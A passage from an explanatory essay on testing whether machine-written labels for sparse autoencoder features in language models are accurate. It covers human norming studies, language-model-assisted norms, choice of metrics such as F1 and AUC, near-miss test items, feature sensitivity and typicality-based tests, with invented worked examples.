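Some labels fail at this stage because they are ambiguous. Given the label "dates", a few participants might think of the fruit and write "medjool". Researchers who collect norms usually prevent this by adding a word in brackets, as Devereux and colleagues did with "seal (animal)" and "organ (musical instrument)". Explainers rarely have a reason to add one, since the texts they are given make the meaning obvious. A judge model would probably use the calendar sense without noting the other meaning, so an automated score may never reveal the ambiguity.

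To measure it, the researcher can sort the participants by the sense they had in mind and compute an entropy. Antal and de Almeida use this statistic for the names that people give to a picture:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of participants who chose sense i. If everyone chooses the same sense, H is 0. If 90% choose the calendar sense and 10% the fruit, H is 0.47 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit. Changing the label to "calendar dates" should bring H close to 0.

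Vague scope is a more common problem, especially in labels that contain the words "related to". A label such as "terms related to food" clearly covers "bread", but it may or may not cover "fork", "hungry" or "waiter". Participants' lists for such a label would have little in common, so its openness would be high. The share of disputed items in step 4 is a better sign of vagueness than openness, because a clear label can also have high openness. "Tree" has an openness of 0.78, yet few people hesitate over whether an oak is a tree. If people dispute half of the items, the label gives no clear prediction for them, and a good score on the other half is weak evidence of how well the label describes the feature's full range.

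A label can also leave unclear how general it is. "Verse numbers" might mean numbers in the Bible, in any scripture, or in songs and poems too. If nearly all the listed members come from the Bible but the judges also accept verse numbers from the Qur'an and a hymn book, the label is broader than the listed members suggest, and a test built only from them would miss part of its range.

Antal and de Almeida collected the name of each pictured object and its more general category as two separate answers, which they say no earlier norming study had done. A researcher could adapt this by showing new participants the accepted items without the label and asking for the most natural name for the items, then for a broader category that includes them. If the label matches the second answer better than the first, it is probably too general. Of the two descriptions of feature 1424, for example, "date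 expressions" is the broader category and "day of the month" is the more exact name.

A label can pass all these checks and still be false, because they only ensure that it is definite enough for a test of the feature to be informative.

### Extending norms with language models

Norming takes a lot of human labour, so researchers have tried using language models for some of it. In an early attempt, Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 list properties for 1,854 objects. Each prompt began with three worked examples from the norms of McRae and colleagues. They repeated this 30 times with different examples, much as a norming study would use 30 participants, and set a frequency cut-off of four. This left about 67 properties per object, compared with 36 in the CSLB norms and 13 in those of McRae and colleagues.

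Hansen and Hebart checked the lists mostly indirectly, on the reasoning that people should judge two objects to be similar if they share many properties. For the 317 objects in all three sets, the correlation with human similarity judgments was 0.62 for GPT-3, 0.63 for CSLB and 0.56 for McRae and colleagues. This supports the lists as a whole but doesn't establish that any particular property is true. Thirty runs of one model are also less independent than thirty people, because the same false property can appear in every run.

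Suresh and colleagues divided the work differently in NOVA, their set of norms for 786 concrete nouns. People supplied all the properties. The researchers used GPT-3 to help merge near-identical wordings, then used other models to judge which properties were true of which nouns. The human data were fairly sparse, since 50 participants saw up to 75 nouns each, an average of fewer than five people per noun.

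To choose the models, they compared several with the human judges on the 6,122 pairs that the judges had accepted or rejected unanimously. They scored each model with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well the model tells true pairs from false ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true pairs that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false pairs it accepts. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A model that guesses at random scores 0. One that accepts 93.3% of true pairs and 6.7% of false ones scores 3.

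Flan-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, did well but accepted too many false pairs. Suresh and colleagues therefore passed each pair it accepted to GPT-4o and kept only the pairs that GPT-4o also accepted. This combination scored above 3, better than GPT-4o alone. They then used it to fill in all the pairs that people had not listed, which raised the average number of properties per concept from about 20 to about 700.

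Some of this increase may come from false positives, as Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. A d′ of 3 could also come from a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Most of the 6.4 million pairs are false, so that false-alarm rate would add well over 100,000 wrong entries to the norms. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile. Flan-T5 accepted 534,010 pairs, or about 679 per concept, so an average of 700 would mean that GPT-4o rejected almost none of them, unless one of the figures comes from a different stage. The reference set contains only pairs on which people agreed, so the models' accuracy on the disputed 40% is unknown, and those pairs have no single correct answer.

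A separate experiment gives some reassurance. Suresh and colleagues showed 31 students sets of three objects and asked which of two was more similar to the third. The researchers chose 1,424 sets for which NOVA and the human-only lists gave opposite answers, and the majority answer matched NOVA's 86.2% of the time. But the human-only lists were a weak baseline. They placed "accordion" closer to "geyser" than to "flute", presumably because so few people had described each object.

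For feature labels, a model can reasonably propose members and near-misses and sort thousands of items, as long as people judge a random sample of its decisions. Reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately would be better than combining them in d′, because wrongly accepted items make a label look too broad and wrongly rejected ones make it look too narrow. Using a second model to check the first one's acceptances also seems worth copying.

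Existing norms sometimes already contain the necessary lists. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, wanted to measure which attributes language models associate with social groups. There are no correct answers to check these associations against, so they first tested their method on the norms of McRae and colleagues, using 12 pairs of opposite properties, such as hot and cold, with a median of 17 concepts per pair. They recovered the human answers well from the probabilities that nine models gave to sentences such as "The oven is hot" and "The oven is cold". For a feature labeled "hot things", the same lists would supply members and non-members.

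### A test with animal words

Participants in an AI alignment course tried a quicker check on Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They used the 2-billion-parameter model and 111 animals whose names are single tokens. For each animal, they wrote a sentence such as "The dog is a mammal", ran the model on it, and found the five features most active on the animal's name. They then searched the features' 555 machine-written labels for references to the animal, its class (such as mammals or birds), or animals in general.

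Most of the labels contained no such reference. The most active feature had a matching label for only 12 of the 111 animals, and the second most active feature had one for 29.

These numbers probably make the labels look worse than they are. The search matched text patterns, so it would not match a label about "equine" matters to the word "horse". It also rejected a label about seafood dishes, which could be roughly right for a feature that fires on "salmon".

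The choice of layer is a more serious weakness. The test used only the model's last layer, layer 25, on the assumption that concepts would be most developed there. But the last layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next word, and in all 111 sentences the word after the animal was "is". A feature that helps predict a verb could have an accurate label that mentions no animals. The test also didn't examine where else the features fire, so it cannot show that any particular label is false.

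Human judges would fix the first problem by reading "The salmon is a fish" alongside each label and deciding whether the label covers the marked word. Repeating the test in earlier layers would help with the second problem. Even then, the test would measure only each label's recall on animal words, which may be a small part of what the feature fires on.

### Labels that are hard to norm

Nearly all of these norms cover concrete nouns. The 786 concepts in NOVA, the 638 in the CSLB norms and the 1,854 that GPT-3 described are all physical objects. But 50 of the 117 categories in the recent British norms are abstract, and Antal and de Almeida list property norms that include verbs, adjectives and prepositions.

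Many features respond to grammar, format or position. Participants could easily list plural nouns, but most would fail to list examples of "closing brackets in nested code", and "the first word after a line break" could be any word. For format and position, a computer program can often replace the participants. A text pattern can find every "3:16" in a collection of texts, and a further rule can exclude clock times. People are still useful for the cases the rule gets wrong.

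Grammatical labels are harder to handle because ordinary participants may not know what a linking verb is. The researcher needs judges with some training in linguistics, and will probably have fewer of them. The method doesn't apply to labels such as "promotes plural verbs", because they describe the feature's effect on the output, which only an intervention can test.

Cost also limits the method. Suresh and colleagues paid $1.40 for about 110 judgments and $4 for 20 minutes of listing. At those rates, norming one label with 60 one-minute lists and ten judgments on each of 100 items would cost about $25. That is a small price when an important conclusion depends on the label, but norming 100,000 labels would cost about $2.5 million. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring the same number by detection would cost $588.

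## Choosing test items and a metric that expose wrong labels

After deciding what a label covers, a researcher can check whether the feature fires on those inputs and stays at zero on others. Huang and colleagues did this for labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They call this the observational mode because they record activations without changing the model.

### Building sentences from the label

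Huang and colleagues audited only labels with high simulation scores. They counted about 1,700 neurons with a label that scored at least 0.8, and drew 300 of these neurons at random.

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each one into a sentence. The neuron should fire on all of them. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron fires, then asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covers the words there. If a phrase had several tokens, the neuron only had to fire on one of them.

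They also checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. Most mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't have direct access to the letters inside a token. For those labels, they used a text pattern to determine what each label covered.

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. To combine the two, Huang and colleagues used the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

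F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 only if precision and recall are both 1, and it is 0 if either is 0. The 300 labels averaged an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with randomly chosen neurons. The real labels therefore carried information, but they were wrong far more often than you would expect from a score of 0.8.

Some errors are odd. A neuron labeled "the word 'most' and words related to comparison" fired on "most people" but not "the most talented artist in the group", although only the second phrase makes a comparison. Another, labeled as responding to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not "herself".

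The recall figure may slightly understate the labels' quality. GPT-4 wrote them from each neuron's strongest activations, while the audit counted any value above zero as firing, and a neuron can be slightly above zero on a large share of tokens. The low threshold doesn't similarly explain the precision of 0.64, because a higher threshold could only have lowered it.

Huang and colleagues also trained a weighted sum of several neurons' activations to match the label. Sixteen neurons with similar labels reached an F1 of 0.73, but sixteen random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. Most of the improvement probably came from the training rather than from choosing neurons with similar labels.

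### How a wrong label gets a high simulation score

Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. Huang and colleagues use this example to explain why simulation is unlikely to reveal the error.

They describe a simulation score as based on ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", and the label gives the right prediction for each. The error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If a share p of all texts contains "2001", the chance of this is

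1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%, and the label will almost always get a perfect score. A test that samples from what the label covers would use "2001" in about half of its sentences and give a precision of 0.5.

The argument depends on "2001" being missing from the top texts. A text that mentions 2000 is probably more likely than a random one to also mention 2001, so simulation has a somewhat better chance than 5p. But the problem remains for most pairs of a true and a false member.

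Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. This suggests that a label scoring 0.95 deserves no more trust than one scoring 0.8. It is only weak evidence about whether either is better than a label scoring 0.2, because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range of scores weakens correlations. If the two measures were normally distributed and had a correlation of 0.5 across all neurons, the correlation within the top 0.6% of simulation scores would be below 0.2.

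### A worked example with verse numbers

In this invented example, a researcher suspects that a feature labeled "verse numbers" responds to more than verses, and puts together 200 short texts. Eighty contain a marked item, and the other 120 are random texts without one.

| Test items | Texts | Texts on which the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Verse references ("John 3:16") | 40 | 36 |
| Clock times ("at 3:16 pm") | 10 | 8 |
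| Ratios ("a 3:1 mixture") | 10 | 2 |
| Section numbers ("section 3.16") | 10 | 0 |
| Dates ("16 March") | 10 | 0 |
| Random texts | 120 | 0 |

The feature fires on 46 texts. The label "verse numbers" covers 40 texts, including 36 of those 46, so its precision is 36/40 = 0.90 and its recall is 36/46 = 0.78. The researcher can score other labels on the same texts without running the model again.

| Label | Texts covered | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
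|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse numbers | 40 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Numbers with a colon | 60 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Verse numbers and clock times | 50 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Dates | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

The best label is "verse numbers and clock times", which the researcher can see only because the test includes near-misses. With only the 40 verse references and 120 random texts, the top three labels would all have a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95, so the researcher would have no reason to doubt the original label.

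Near-misses are most useful when rival labels give different predictions for them. Clock times separate "verse numbers" from "numbers with a colon" and "verse numbers and clock times", and ratios separate the last two. Section numbers don't separate any of these top three labels, but they would count against a label such as "numbers that refer to a part of a text".

Accuracy, the share of all texts on which the label's prediction is right, is much less informative here. The label "dates" is wrong about every text on which the feature fires and about every date, yet its accuracy is 0.72. A label that covered no texts would have a higher accuracy, 0.77.

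The F1 scores also depend on how many texts of each kind the researcher happened to include. "Numbers with a colon" scores 0.87 and "verse numbers" scores 0.84. If the test had 30 ratios instead of 10, and the feature still fired on a fifth of them, "verse numbers" would score higher, at 0.80 to 0.77. The ranking would reverse without any change in the feature, so small differences in F1 on a hand-built test are a poor basis for choosing between labels. The firing rate for each kind of item is more stable and worth reporting next to F1.

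### How common each kind of input is

The invented test has four times as many verse references as clock times. Most text is nothing like that. Suppose a million tokens of ordinary text contain 10 verse references and 200 clock times. At the rates in the test, the feature would fire on 9 of the verses and 160 of the clock times. Ignoring everything else in the text, the recall of "verse numbers" would be

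9 / (9 + 160) ≈ 0.05

compared with 0.78 in the test. Its precision is still 0.90, but its F1 falls to 0.10. The label "clock times", which would have scored 0.29 on the 200 texts, now scores 0.87.

Weighting each test item by the number of ordinary inputs it represents gives the same result. Each verse reference in the test represents 10/40 = 0.25 references in the million tokens, and each clock time represents 200/10 = 20. The estimated firing rate for clock times comes from only ten texts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. As the rate rises across that range, the recall of "verse numbers" falls from 0.09 to 0.04, so it is low throughout.

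Which figure matters depends on what the label is for. The balanced test better shows what the feature distinguishes, since verse references are too rare in ordinary text to reveal much. Someone monitoring the feature while the model is in use needs the figure from ordinary text, because clock times will cause about 95% of the feature's activations.

The random texts are weaker evidence than they seem. If each of the 120 texts has about 20 tokens, the researcher has seen the feature stay at zero on 2,400 ordinary tokens. At the usual 95% confidence level, the feature could still fire on as many as one ordinary token in 800. In a million tokens, that rate would add about 1,250 activations, seven times as many as the verses and clock times produce together. A few dozen more random texts wouldn't lower this limit much. It is more efficient to run the model over a large collection of text, draw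 a random sample of the places where the feature fires, and have judges decide which ones the label covers. The share it covers is a direct estimate of the label's recall in ordinary text.

### Which metrics fall when the label is wrong

The label "dates" got a decent accuracy score because accuracy counts every text that the label correctly excludes. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 metrics for such faults, most of them from published evaluations, by testing whether each metric's score falls when a correct label is made worse.

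A metric compares two lists, one with the feature's activation on each input and one recording which inputs the label covers. The tests alter the second list:

- In the missing-labels test, they start with the correct label's list and delete half of the covered inputs at random. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they mark random further inputs as covered until the list is about twice as long. This imitates a label that is too broad.

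They scaled all metrics from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by that much for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They used real neurons from image and language models, as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly, with firing rates ranging from about half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

Five metrics passed: F1, intersection over union (IoU), correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. IoU is the number of inputs where the label applies and the feature fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It always ranks labels in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Cosine similarity resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first, so it is sensitive to a feature's average activation. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, suits judges who give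 graded predictions because it summarizes precision and recall over every possible cut-off.

Recall and precision each failed one test, as expected. More surprisingly, accuracy and AUC also failed. AUC is the chance that a random input on which the feature fires gets a higher prediction than a random input on which it doesn't, with ties counting as half. Accuracy and AUC are standard in machine learning and work on features that fire often, but they fail on rare features, as a short calculation shows.

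Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of a million inputs, and the correct label covers exactly those. A broader label that covers the same 1,000 inputs plus 1,000 others has a precision of 0.5. Its accuracy is still 0.999, because it is wrong on only 1,000 of the million inputs. Its AUC also stays close to 1, because AUC compares the inputs on which the feature fires with the 999,000 on which it doesn't, and the label wrongly covers only about one in a thousand of the latter.

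| Metric | Correct label | Half the covered inputs missing | Twice as many inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC or balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

SAE features usually activate rarely, which is a problem for several popular scores. Neuronpedia's fuzzing score is a balanced accuracy, and the surprisal and embedding scores of Paulo and colleagues are AUCs. Testing on equal numbers of activating and random texts doesn't help. Balanced accuracy calculates accuracy separately for each group, so its expected value doesn't depend on the mix, and changing the mix doesn't make a random text more likely to contain something that the label wrongly covers.

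Near-misses help because they deliberately put those inputs into the test, but they don't entirely fix the metric. In the verse example, "numbers with a colon" and "verse numbers and clock times" have balanced accuracies of 0.95 and 0.96, while their F1 scores are 0.87 and 0.92.

### Why top-and-random sampling fails

Correlation passes both tests when the inputs are a random sample. Oikarinen and colleagues also computed it on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, in the style of Bills and colleagues. With this sample, it failed the extra-labels test because the correlation fell for only 60% of the real neurons.

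As in the "2000 and 2001" example, a false alarm can lower the score only if it is among the 25 random inputs. If the feature fires on a share q of inputs and the label covers twice as many, the false alarms also make up a share q, and the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − q)²⁵. This chance is 93% for a feature that fires on one input in ten, 22% for one in a hundred, and 2.5% for one in a thousand. In the simulations, the score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of trials, so the lack of false alarms in the sample seems to explain the failure completely.

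A large random sample is the obvious remedy, but the simulated neurons had 500,000 inputs each, and paying a judge to read that many for every feature would be too expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can still oversample strong activations if they then correct for it, as the weights of 0.25 and 20 did for verses and clock times. However, weighting cannot correct for kinds of input missing from the sample.

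A good metric must pass both tests, but passing them doesn't prove that a metric is good. The tests delete and add inputs at random, whereas a real label that is too broad covers inputs that resemble the right ones. But when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random additions with real broader categories, the results were essentially the same.

They also compared the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. A good metric should score correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and guessing scores close to 0, correlation did best with 0.88, while F1 reached 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.66. Correlation probably beat F1 because it uses the strength of each activation, not only whether the neuron is active.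 Output neurons may behave differently from neurons in hidden layers, so the exact order of the metrics matters less than the poor result for top-and-random sampling.

F1, with precision and recall, seems the best default for a yes-or-no test of a feature label. Correlation is better when the judge predicts activation strengths and the inputs include a fair sample of ordinary text.

### Incomplete lists favour narrow labels

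The metrics rely on a complete list of covered inputs, but human participants and language models never produce one. If the researcher draws negative examples from ordinary text, some will contain covered items that nobody listed.

Suppose a feature fires on every date, but all 50 listed items put the month first. The ordinary texts contain another 50 dates with the day first, and the researcher counts them as not covered. The correct label, "dates", gets a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The label "dates in American order" gets the same scores, so the test cannot distinguish the correct label from one that is too narrow.

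Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such a list is in effect the altered list from their missing-labels test. Most evaluations that use generated examples therefore rely on metrics that fail this test, such as precision or the difference between the feature's average activation on generated inputs and on the rest. Gaps in the list hardly affect these metrics, which is a reason to use them, but it also means they are poor at detecting labels that are too narrow.

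They find Huang and colleagues' remedy the most promising. A list is good enough for measuring precision, which only requires a fair sample of what the label covers. Measuring recall requires starting with inputs on which the feature fires and having a judge decide whether the label covers each one. For a list from human participants, the judges would see the listed items and a sample of texts that activate the feature, and anything they had not judged would count as unknown. They would then accept "1 January 2007" as a date even though no participant had listed it. A model could instead judge every text in the test, which would leave no text unjudged but add the model's mistakes.

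Precision measured on a list can still be too high, because the first items that come to mind are likely to be typical, and the feature may not activate on less typical ones.

### Searching for near-misses

People can list near-misses for "verse numbers" from the label, but for many features the important near-misses are hard to guess, so researchers have looked for ways to find them automatically.

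Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose negative examples that are similar to the sentences that activate the feature, since these are more likely to contradict a label that is too broad. They report that this exposes biases in existing labeling methods. To make labels more precise, they also replace single-phrase labels with structured descriptions in several components, which an explainer revises step by step.

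The SAE itself can also supply near-misses, because features that add similar patterns to the model's internal state often have related meanings. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels on up to 50 texts that activate the feature, 50 random texts that don't, and up to 50 harder negatives, which activate a feature with a similar pattern but not the one being tested. For a verse feature, the harder negatives might be texts that activate a neighbouring feature for chapter numbers. The paper reports results for random and harder negatives separately, which is good practice because an average would hide that a label works only on the easy texts. However, this method can supply near-misses only for distinctions for which the SAE has another feature.

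Texts written to fit a label can be just as useful for exposing a wrong label. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that had been labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written from that label failed to activate the feature, because it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, the label fits all the activating examples and has a recall of 1 on them, but its precision is close to zero.

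*SAGE* (2025) turns this into a cycle. A language-model agent writes several labels for a feature, designs texts to test them, measures the activations and revises the labels. Starting with several labels lets the agent write texts for which the labels predict different activations, such as the clock times used for the verse feature.

### A search for exceptions to "reasoning" labels

The most demanding search so far concerns features that researchers had linked to reasoning. The usual evidence for such a feature is that it fires more on worked solutions than on ordinary text. But worked solutions are also full of words like "wait" and "let", which could be what the feature responds to. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested this alternative in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The conference version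 of the paper has the title *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

In each combination, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. They found the tokens on which each feature fires most strongly and inserted three of them into ordinary web text. This should make little difference to a feature that tracks reasoning, but between 45% and 90% of the features became clearly more active.

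That range includes small effects. Ma and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the inserted words raised a feature's activation, took the largest effect among several ways of inserting them, and counted any feature that reached at least 0.2. In the three models they describe in most detail, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations. So for many features, a few words explain a good part of the activation but perhaps not all of it.

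They examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. For each one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the strongest examples, guessed what the feature responds to, and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Texts without reasoning that contain the suspected pattern. These counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- Paraphrases of those reasoning texts that keep the argument but change the wording. These counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

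Gemini had up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classed 236 of them with high confidence as something else. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". Others responded to the formal style of textbook problems, as in "We are given".

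This is strong evidence against calling any of these features "reasoning" without qualification, but weaker evidence about how wrong the label is. A determined search can find three exceptions to almost any label, even one that is right 99% of the time, and the number of rounds it took is a poor measure of how common the exceptions are. Running the same search on features with well-established labels would show how often a good label survives. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features. A model could still represent reasoning through many features together.

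Counterexamples found by a search belong in a separate part of the results, because adding them to the items for F1 would lower the score by an amount that depends mostly on how long the search went on. A better use of each counterexample is to identify the kind of input behind it, collect a fresh sample of that kind, and measure how often the feature fires on that sample.

### When the feature is at fault

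In the verse example, the feature did not fire on 4 of 40 verse references. A better label might explain this, for instance if all four came from the same book of the Bible. Or the feature may fail to fire on some verse references for no reason anyone could put into words.

Tian and colleagues measure this directly with feature sensitivity, the share of texts similar to a feature's activating examples that also activate the feature. They leave labels out of the procedure so that a bad label cannot lower the result. For each feature, they give GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples, with ten tokens on either side of the activating token, and have it write ten similar texts. The sensitivity is the share of those ten that activate the feature. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too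 general.

They sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features and kept 2,061. The others fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, or often stopped firing when the examples were cut short. Most of the features they kept had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

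Ten texts per feature is a small sample, so chance accounts for some of the 82, though it can hardly account for the 23. A feature that fires on 80% of such texts in the long run still has a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten.

The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues had annotators compare texts with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, the annotators rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the texts that did activate the feature as indistinguishable, so the imitations were nearly as good as the originals.

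A feature's sensitivity is a rough ceiling on its label's precision. If a verse feature fires on only 90% of close imitations of its own examples, a precision of 0.90 for "verse numbers" is about as good as any short description can achieve, and rewording the label would be a waste of time. If the feature's sensitivity is close to 1, the four misses probably have a pattern that a better label could describe.

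The ceiling seems to be lower in larger SAEs. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is that a specialized feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature can stay at zero on algebra because another feature already covers it. The label "mathematics" then has exceptions that only someone who knows about the other feature can explain. These figures probably overstate the sensitivity of the larger SAEs, since the filters removed 79% of the features in the largest ones and 51% in those with 65,000. Rare features and those that depend on a long context were the most likely to be removed.

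## Testing whether the strongest activations are the most typical examples

Precision, recall and F1 depend on whether a feature fires, not on how strongly. A label such as "birds" could score perfectly on all three even if its feature responded much more strongly to turkeys than to robins, which few readers of the label would expect. Simulation scores reflect activation strength, but they mix errors about strength with errors about whether the feature fires. Psychologists have measured for decades which examples of a category people consider best, and their ratings can be used to test strength separately.

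### What makes a good example

In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published ratings of typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. An orange, for instance, is a very typical fruit, and a squash is not. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which turned the ratings into a machine-readable dataset, reports that they cover 552 items in ten categories. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) describes typicality as highly reproducible across individuals. Typicality also predicts how people perform in other tasks. For example, they recognize a robin as a bird faster than they recognize a penguin as one.

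Rosch and Carolyn Mervis proposed in the same year that some members of a category are more typical than others because they share more properties with the rest. To score an item, they counted how many members have each of its properties and added up the counts. Suppose a category contains five birds. The robin, sparrow and canary fly and sing, the duck flies and swims, and the penguin only swims. Four birds fly, three sing and two swim, so the robin scores 4 + 3 = 7, the duck 4 + 2 = 6 and the penguin 2.

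Saxe and his co-authors show mathematically that typicality also emerges in very simple neural networks that learn to predict the properties of items without any typicality ratings. This is some reason to expect similar gradients of typicality inside language models, although they are far more complex.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, measured typicality and category membership separately. They asked 24 students to rate how typical items were of a category, and 30 others to decide whether each item belonged to it. The second group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but often disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and some changed their minds when they repeated the task later. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

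Typicality depends on more than shared properties. Lawrence Barsalou found in 1985 that some ratings depend on how close an item is to an ideal. The ideal food to eat on a diet has no calories, although few diet foods come close to that. Typicality also depends on how often people encounter an item as a member of the category, which differs from how common the word is. "Chicken" is a common word, but people seldom encounter chickens as examples of birds.

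### From ratings to a test

For the label "birds", a researcher could turn these ideas into a test as follows.

1. Take about 30 items that judges have already accepted as members of the category.
2. Have 20 people who know nothing about the feature rate how good an example of the label each item is, on a scale from 1 to 7.
3. Put each item into several neutral sentences, record the feature's activation on the item's own tokens, and average over the sentences.
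4. Rank the items by rating and by activation, and compare the two rankings.

The usual measure for the last step is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The following invented example uses only six birds.

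| Item | Rank by human rating | Rank by activation | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Eagle | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Duck | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Chicken | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Penguin | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Six items can be put in 720 different orders, and 12 of those agree with the human order at least this well, so the probability of such a close match by chance is 1.7%. That is small for one feature, but a researcher who tested 1,000 features this way would expect about 17 matches this close by chance. More items help, but even with 30, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

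The test should leave out non-members because they can inflate the correlation between activation strength and typicality. Suppose it includes 20 birds and 20 other things, and people rate all the birds higher. The feature fires on every bird, with strengths unrelated to typicality, and stays at zero on everything else. The correlation would be about zero among the birds but about 0.80 over all 40 items, because the feature separates birds from non-birds, which precision and recall already measure.

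The sentences used to present the test items also need care. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put each word into the template "This is a …" and examined only the word's own tokens. That is a sensible starting point, but it produces some odd sentences, such as "This is a furniture", and one template is probably not enough. In another experiment, they put adjectives before nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and compared the SAE features active on the noun with and without the adjective. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features active on the bare noun fell to zero when the adjective was added. A bird feature's response to "robin" could depend just as much on the words around it, so each item should appear in the same set of varied sentences.

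### Word frequency and token count

Typical members of a category often have common names. If a feature also responds more strongly to common words, its activations will match the ratings even if it has no connection with typicality. A partial correlation estimates how much of the match remains after allowing for frequency:

r(T,A | F) = (r(T,A) − r(T,F) · r(A,F)) / √((1 − r(T,F)²)(1 − r(A,F)²))

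Suppose typicality and activation have a rank correlation of 0.50, and each has a rank correlation of 0.60 with word frequency. Controlling for frequency reduces the correlation between typicality and activation to (0.50 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.22, so most of the apparent match was due to frequency.

However, this correction can remove too much. Barsalou's work suggests that an item becomes more typical when people often encounter it as a member of the category, and that kind of frequency partly overlaps with word frequency. It seems best to report the correlation with and without the correction.

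The number of tokens in a word can also distort the ranking. "Robin" may be one token and "cockatoo" three. If the researcher uses the highest activation on any of a word's tokens, words with more tokens have more chances to reach a high value. If the researcher averages over the tokens, one strong activation counts for less in those words. The simplest solution is to compare only words with the same number of tokens, but the researcher can also add token count to the partial correlation. Shani and colleagues found that token count didn't explain their typicality results, but they measured whole representations, and a single feature may be more sensitive to token count.

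### How high the correlation could be

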